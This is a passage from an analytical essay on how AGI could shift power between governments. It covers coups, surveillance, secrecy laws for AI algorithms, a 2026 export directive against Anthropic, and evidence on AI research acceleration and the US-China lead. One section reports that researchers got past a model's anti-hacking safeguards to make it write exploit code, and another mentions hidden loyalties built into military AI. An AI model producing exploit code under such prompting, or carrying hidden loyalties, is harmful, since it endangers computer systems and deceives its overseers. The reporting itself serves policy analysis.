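A democracy has the most to lose from a successful coup, which would end peaceful transfers of power. In a one-party state, the more likely victims are other factions of the party. A leader there may want personal control of military AI as protection from rivals, but that control would make the danger worse. Many autocrats protect themselves by keeping several armed forces that watch one another. Replacing those forces with one AI system would remove that protection. If the system came from abroad, its developer might be able to build a hidden loyalty into it, a more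 serious version of the button that Putin fears someone abroad could press.

### How AGI could strengthen governments

The abilities that make a coup easier could also make an established government much harder to overthrow. Bullock and colleagues begin with the cost of watching people. If a city has 10,000 cameras and one person can monitor 20 at once, watching them all day and night would take 500 people at any moment, or about 2,100 employees working 40 hours a week. Software could monitor every camera and alert a person only when it detected something unusual.

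Cheaper monitoring would allow governments to enforce minor laws that they now mostly ignore. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law had always forbidden this, but police could use their judgement about when to enforce it. Bullock and colleagues worry that "perfect enforcement" would remove that flexibility and could make existing laws oppressive. They also note that it might push legislators to repeal bad laws.

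AI officials could make a government fairer as well as stronger. According to Bullock and colleagues, the IRS's automated audits focus on claims for a tax credit for low earners, partly because those returns are simple enough for the software to process. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of rich people. But if one system made decisions for many agencies, whoever controlled it could change millions of decisions at once.

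The strongest governments would combine these abilities with police and soldiers that never refused an order. An essay in The New Atlantis predicts that governments will scan communications for signs of discontent before anyone acts on it. It calls such a state an "AI Leviathan" after *Leviathan*, in which Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that only a powerful sovereign could save people from constant violence. The essay predicts that some people will defend this state as the only alternative to attacks by AI-equipped drones, but warns that people could lose their capacity to think freely under it.

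Governments probably would not always act on what they learned. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which software identified fraudulent companies and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for handling the results. Citizens and companies could also use AI to hide, for example by creating false identities or very complicated financial arrangements. Bullock and colleagues reply that AGI might help governments understand that complexity. The New Atlantis adds that states which fail to adapt won't endure, leaving only those that learned to use AI. That may be true over decades, but many badly run states have survived for a long time.

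Courts and elections could limit surveillance in a democracy, but only if judges and voters could find out how the government used it. The argument that AGI would strengthen the state best fits a one-party state such as China, which has fewer legal limits and more computing power than most countries. An oil-funded autocracy could buy the same tools and gain more control over its citizens, but it might have to rely on foreign chips and engineers, which would give its supplier leverage over it.

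### How a state could be both too strong and too weak

Bullock and colleagues use an idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, to explain how AGI could strengthen and weaken governments at the same time. The idea is that a free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a population organised enough to restrain it. A state too weak to protect anyone's rights is an "absent Leviathan", and one that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan". Freedom survives only in the narrow corridor between the two, and only while the state and society keep adapting to each other.

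AGI could make both the state and its opponents more powerful, and the two need not gain equally in every field. A government might be able to read every citizen's messages but not to understand the models its main AI company is training. It might easily prevent a demonstration but fail to stop a small group from making a virus, leaving most people less free and no safer.

One danger can also lead to the other. If drone attacks frighten people into accepting constant surveillance, a weak state may become a despotic one. If people then stop trusting the police and move their money and conversations to hidden networks, the government may lose its ability to tax and regulate them. The New Atlantis expects both outcomes in different places, with a few heavily policed states surrounded by regions that nobody effectively governs.

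*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to estimate how the power of states and societies has changed. It places the United States inside the corridor, with a slightly stronger state relative to society than Britain has. China leaves the corridor on the despotic side after 1949, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has a weak state and a weak society. These results largely agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's classifications, but this is weak confirmation because the models may have learned those classifications from the book.

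The theory's main weakness is that nobody can measure the corridor's width in advance. Almost any outcome can be made to fit the theory afterwards, and it doesn't estimate how much surveillance or private power a democracy could withstand. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the balance varies with each country's history. They are somewhat reassured by how democracies adapted to industrialisation, through social insurance and collective bargaining. But at the time, employers and armies still needed the workers who benefited from those reforms.

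The United States could leave the corridor in either direction. China is already outside it, and the larger danger there is that AGI would remove society's remaining leverage and make a return impossible. An autocracy funded by natural resources can already combine the two failures, as in Equatorial Guinea, where the state outside the security services has remained rudimentary. AGI could strengthen those services without improving schools or clinics.

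Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of important government decisions and using technology that lets agencies analyse data without seeing everyone's private information. They admit that protecting privacy can make legitimate police work harder. Strong encryption would shield a dissident from the government, but it could also hide someone building a biological weapon. Restricting powerful AI to the government would keep it from the weapon builder but also deprive journalists, opposition parties and courts of tools they might need to check on the government.

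## Why governments might make AGI algorithms state secrets

Restricting powerful AI to the government would achieve little if anyone could read how to build it, so a government that feared terrorists or foreign rivals would have reason to hide the methods as well as the machines. Military secrets have usually been hard to use even for someone who knew them. For example, a spy with complete plans for an aircraft carrier would still need a shipyard to build it.

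A published algorithm can be easy for others to use. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their paper was under 20 pages long, and its central formula fits on one line. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to build its GPT models.

A good algorithm is also more useful to a rival that has more chips. Suppose an American company finds a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. If the method worked for everything that China's estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents do, learning it would help China as much as getting another 9.2 million, far more than anyone could smuggle in. A government that tries to keep chips out of China but lets its companies discuss such methods freely could lose much of what the controls gain.

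Governments also can't undo a leak. The United States can revoke a chip export licence to stop future shipments, but it can't take back a method that foreign engineers have already learned. Publication can't be undone either, so when officials are unsure how important a discovery is, they have reason to keep it secret and decide later whether to publish.

Governments might make AGI algorithms state secrets because companies may not protect them well enough. Companies already hide many of their methods from competitors, but they may reveal a trade secret whenever that is good for business, for example to attract researchers who want to publish. Their security may also be good enough to stop a competitor but not a foreign intelligence service. Even a state secret could eventually be stolen or rediscovered.

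### Four kinds of secret

A government could hide several things about an AI system, and a rival would gain something different from each.

| What the government hides | What a rival could do with it | How it might get out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Improve every model it trains from then on | A document, a conversation or a departing employee |
| Model weights | Run and modify one model | Someone copies a very large file |
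| Capabilities, or what a model can do | Learn what is possible and how far ahead the leader is | A product launch, a test score or a boast |
| Research results, or what a model discovers | Use the discovery without owning the model | A paper, a software fix or an attack |

A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights and algorithms secret, and most American frontier companies make their money this way. Hiding the model's capabilities would hurt sales more, because it is hard to sell a product without saying what it does. A dangerous research result, however, may have no commercial value. For example, if a model found a way to break the encryption that banks use, its owner might lose little by keeping the method secret.

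### What American law could reach

Presidents set the rules for classifying information by executive order. The current order, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It does not cover a training method that a company develops with its own money, however dangerous the method may be. If the company signs a contract for secret research, its work can be classified, so the government could classify a great deal of private research through a Manhattan Project for AGI without any new law.

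The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further by making all information about the design of nuclear weapons secret unless the government released it. People call this information "born secret". A physicist who works out a bomb design at home cannot legally publish it, even if she has never seen a government document. The act might cover a warhead design that an AI model produced, but it does not cover the method that trained the model.

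Congress could pass a similar law for AI, though it would have trouble deciding what it should cover. The same training method might produce both a codebreaker and a medical assistant, whereas few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a warhead.

A 1979 court case tested the born-secret rule. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication because the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. That September a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information from Charles Hansen, a programmer. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional.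 The case suggests that a judge may accept censorship when the feared harm is great enough, but also that an injunction against one author is useless once another has worked out the same thing.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention, even one developed without public money. Violating such an order can be punished by up to two years in prison. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It did so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks. Both orders drew protests, and the government withdrew them within the year. An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent.

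Of these laws, export control is best able to reach a private laboratory, because it covers unpublished technology in private hands. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department could forbid a laboratory from explaining a new training method to its French or Chinese employees. It would have much more trouble stopping Americans from sharing the method with one another or publishing it, because the rules generally exempt published information.

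Cryptographers fought over that limit in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. The full appeals court set aside the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Officials would probably do better in court against a company that shares an unpublished method with foreign staff than against a researcher who wants to publish one.

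### The Anthropic directive

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests behind that decision are classified. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

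Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, a week later. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

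Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

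Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used it before. The second, under a separate regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), think that risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they know of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

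It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access. This suggests that House members thought existing law did not cover such access.

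The department could reply that a foreign company can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. But Rozenshtein considered the government's authority at least plausible, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that judges would reject it, because they give the government leeway on national security.

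The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

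More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and on 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued. Three days later, Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the company's efforts to address the risks had "yielded significant progress". Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

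The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government dedicated staff, a share of its compute and earlier access to important new models.

The directive restricted the use of a product that Anthropic had already released to hundreds of millions of people, and did not make any algorithm secret. But it showed that officials can, within hours, stop a private company from sharing its AI by sending a letter, without a new law. The legal case for restricting an unpublished algorithm would be stronger than it was for Fable, because an engineer who explains a method to a foreign colleague actually hands over technology.

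### "Digital nuclear weapons" and a request to pause

On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reports that he said the agency must excel at AI.

Circumstances now are very different from those in which Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, though the comparison makes a similar law sound natural. The American government then owned the whole nuclear weapons industry, which had no private customers. Fable, by contrast, was back on sale to the public the day after Ratcliffe spoke.

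His comparison better fits some discoveries that models might make. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, but it isn't clear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption itself.

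The discussions began in the summer, but the public knew nothing about them for months. At the start of December the NSA warned organisations to move to newer encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

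This is the best case so far for official secrecy about AI. The secret was narrow, publishing the details could have helped criminals as well as foreign spies, and everyone else could protect themselves without learning how an attack might work. Most of the secret's value will also disappear once banks, governments and companies have replaced the vulnerable encryption. However, if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too, so secrecy mainly bought time to replace the encryption. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept the method now known as RSA secret after one of its mathematicians devised it in 1973, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented it and published it in 1977.

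A general training method would be much harder to handle this way. No software update could protect a country from a rival's better algorithm, so governments would have no obvious date to end the secrecy.

### China's list of controlled technologies

China's government can already restrict exports of some AI technologies by law. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, the ministry added speech recognition, text recognition and algorithms that personalise recommendations. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) explains that a company needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates, and a final permit before any transfer.

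On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed 40 more entries, of which 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and require licences for the other 26. Companies could comment until 15 November, but they have had to register transfers of all 40 since the announcement, as National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for requiring companies to register before a revision takes effect and suggests that Beijing is gathering data to help it decide what to license.

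According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the AI technologies banned under the draft would include models with powerful hacking abilities and models trained on "core data", whose exposure could seriously threaten politics, the economy or public order. Frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 operations in training, or ranked in the top ten on a domestic or international leaderboard. For these models, the controls would cover architecture designs and technology for improving training, as well as weights and source code. These controls come closer to making algorithms state secrets than anything the American government has publicly done.

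China would still let foreigners use its models over the internet, the kind of access Lutnick tried to close, but companies would need a licence to transfer the models themselves. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases could get automatic licences. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the licence requirement gives Beijing a veto it can tighten later, and that remote access keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese supplier.

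The commerce ministry says the proposed controls are meant to ensure safety, citing the risk that terrorists or criminals might use AI to attack infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That reason fits the draft's ban on hacking tools but does not explain why it covers chip design and solar panel technology, which suggests that Beijing also wants to protect its industries.

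A government that wants to keep methods at home must also consider the people who know them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Since 15 September 2026, entry and exit regulations have let the commerce ministry and other authorities restrict citizens who break export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

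### What Russian law would allow

Russian law could apply to a private laboratory's algorithm more directly than American law. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets covers scientific and technical achievements of major defence or economic importance that affect national security. Officials may classify information that belongs to a private company or citizen if it is on an official list of secret subjects. The state is supposed to compensate the owner, but one who refuses to sign the compensation agreement can still be punished for revealing the secret. People who have seen the most sensitive material can lose the right to travel abroad for five years, and a government commission can extend this to ten.

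Russia may have few AI algorithms worth hiding, since its army adapts models that foreigners have published. It would have more reason to classify how it uses those models, for example in drones that keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio link.

The treatment of other Russian scientists suggests how broad secrecy laws can affect research. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three hypersonics specialists at an institute in Novosibirsk for treason. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the material in question and found nothing secret. If passing an official check doesn't protect scientists, their safest choice is to publish nothing.

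### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would slow AI research in the country that imposed it as well as abroad. If the American government had classified the transformer in 2017, Chinese companies might have taken longer to build good language models, but so might OpenAI, because the idea came from Google. Researchers in separate secret projects would also repeat one another's mistakes. Secrecy would do less damage if companies had already stopped sharing their best methods, as many have.

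Foreign customers and competitors would respond too. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that overly strict rules encouraged other countries to develop their own encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment. He also thinks weak controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees neither option as clearly better.

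Outside safety testing would suffer next. Amazon's researchers could find the flaw in Fable because they had access to the model, and Anthropic has since invited independent security researchers to report others. If a model or its training method were secret, only people with security clearances could look for such flaws. Secret review can work to some extent. America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have long reviewed each other's classified work. But they had decades to train reviewers, while a government that classified AGI research during a race would have to find them quickly, probably among people who already worked for the companies.

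Public oversight would also weaken. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence and criteria behind his letter, and whether other public models had the same abilities. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* objects that private directives keep companies and the public from knowing what threat the government is addressing.

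VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the handling of encryption was smart. But voters cannot judge decisions they don't know about, and a president could use that secrecy to punish a company for refusing a government request. Some observers suspected such retaliation when Lutnick's letter arrived, because Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Published criteria and a court or committee able to examine the classified evidence would reduce these problems without revealing the algorithms.

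Losing foreign researchers could hurt the United States more than China, because the United States draws more of its AI talent from abroad. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights would affect few ordinary users but would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the people needed to fix safety problems. A long-lasting rule might persuade the best of these employees to work elsewhere, taking with them whatever methods they remembered.

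Secrecy would also make rivals more suspicious. Washington and Beijing have discussed sharing ways to test models before release, which would be harder if either government classified the methods behind the models. A rival may also infer that secret work is under way when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

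## How large a lead could be, and how long it could last

Hiding a method gives a government time, and the value of that time depends on how fast AI is improving. People who expect one state to dominate usually think the leader would speed up before its rivals could copy its methods. People who expect rivals to catch up think that within months the methods would leak or others would find them independently. In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies released unusually detailed but mixed evidence about their own pace.

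### Why counting months misleads

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are usually in months. If China is six months behind, its best model is about as good as the best American model was six months ago. The difference in capability depends on how fast American companies have progressed since then. If they have moved at twice their usual pace, China is behind by what would normally be a year's progress.

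The lag can also grow or shrink. Suppose China starts six months behind a United States that is moving at twice the ordinary pace. A year later, the position depends on China's own pace:

| China's pace | Gap in ordinary progress after a year | Lag in calendar time after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times ordinary | 18 months | 9 months |
| Twice ordinary | 12 months | 6 months |
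| Three times ordinary | none | none |

If both countries move at twice the ordinary pace, the reported lag will stay at six months, but China will be a year of ordinary progress behind. The last row is possible because a country can copy advances faster than another can invent them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At those speeds, a six-month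 lead would equal about 8 to 18 months of progress at the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of calculating this gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

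METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant.

Employees themselves gave more dramatic figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because a person can write code much faster without the whole company making discoveries much faster. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculated that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies only that individual researchers had become more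 than twice as productive.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster. If he is right, the removed evidence contains algorithmic secrets that a government might want to protect.

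METR also says its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure could be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in its view of the possible obstacles, which changed several times during the assessment.

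There is also a more mundane explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies started training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later.

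This matters for the balance of power because Chinese companies can also get a one-off gain from a known technique, and some already have, whereas an intelligence explosion would keep widening the gap. Public data is not yet enough to distinguish the two. The one-off explanation would become hard to believe only if Anthropic's pace rose again well after it had finished scaling up reinforcement learning.

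### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict OpenAI's private code. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. A model with loss L is, roughly, choosing among e^L equally likely continuations. GPT-3.5's loss was 0.99, or about 2.7 choices, and GPT-4's was 0.91, or about 2.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76, or 2.1 choices.

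In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

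Loss can fall seven times as fast without abilities growing seven times as fast, because loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. In his comparison, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3.

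The slow years before 2026 also make the change look more sudden. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

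So the loss curve is better evidence that a stalled company can recover quickly than that AI has begun to improve itself. This should worry whoever is in the lead, because a Chinese company with two years of unused ideas might make a similar jump once it had enough chips.

### Why Google DeepMind's result differs

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

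Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, sounded less cautious a month later. In an interview quoted by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing more and more of the research while the overall pace stays level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
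|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure covers | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | How well base models predict private code | An internal capability index and the human share of coding work |
| Result | Rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Loss falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 | No significant speed-up |
| Main weakness | Favours tasks that are easy to check | Leaves out reinforcement learning | The company's own index |

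These three results measure different things at different companies, so they can't be averaged. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than benchmark trends predict, because real work is messier. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts had implied. Measures of pace can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of its four measures but not on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

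At least one frontier company has probably sped up, by a factor closer to two than to seven, and AI's help is probably part of the reason. The fastest company matters most to a rival government, whatever the average speed-up. But Anthropic's speed-up would become an American lead only if the US government could use the company's models before other countries could copy them.

### How far behind China is

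In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It counted the months between an American model first reaching a given score on its capabilities index and a Chinese model matching it. A similar calculation in October 2025 put open-weight models about three months behind the best models of any kind. That gap was smaller partly because the open-weight group could include American models, such as Meta's. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and were still some months behind the best models overall.

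The scores behind these estimates are imprecise. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, that range covers more than five months of progress. Some of the error affects all models alike and cancels out when Epoch compares them, but a change in the lag from seven months to five could still be noise.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can date a model only from its release. In October Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If a Chinese model matched Mythos seven months after Mythos was released, the real lag would be 11 months. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, which would make the real lag shorter.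 And a model tuned to benchmarks, or trained on an American model's answers, may match the American model's score but be worse at unfamiliar work.

Amodei's remark also suggests that the leading American company is only months ahead of its American competitors. If one company gains a lead over China, those competitors may therefore be likely to catch up with it before China does.

China is less short of chips for a model's final training run than for the thousands of experiments that come before it, or for serving customers afterwards. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that maximum. At that rate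 Huawei's Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks, if its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's. A country that learned the results of another country's experiments could skip many of them.

### How a lead leaks

Some of the knowledge of how to train models faster is public from the start. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware and publish their methods. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. Anyone in China or Russia can read every step. But a trick that works on a small model may fail on a very large one. Finding out which ones still work at that size takes a lot of compute, and frontier companies can keep the results to themselves.

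Rivals can also rediscover what a company hides. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but did not reveal how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own that November, and in January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with an account of the method. OpenAI's lead had lasted about four months, and DeepSeek's publication made the method available to everyone else.

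People carry knowledge when they change jobs. Methods spread quickly among American companies because most of the frontier ones are in California, which refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Movement between countries is slower but can matter more. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American rockets during the Second World War. The American government later suspected him of being a communist, held him under partial house arrest for five years and deported him in 1955 to China, where he led the missile programme.

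Distillation requires only access to a product. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on China. Even if its accusation is accurate, nobody outside the three companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models. Unlike theft, distillation does not work on a model that its developer has not released, because a rival cannot question it. Distillation could help a follower stay close to the best publicly available models, but it would not have helped one copy Mythos between February and June.

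A rival could steal a model before its release. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identified 38 kinds of attack on a model's weights and set out five levels of security against them. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states when they make theft a top priority. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the highest level and that doing so would take years and require government help. It recommended starting with simpler measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them.

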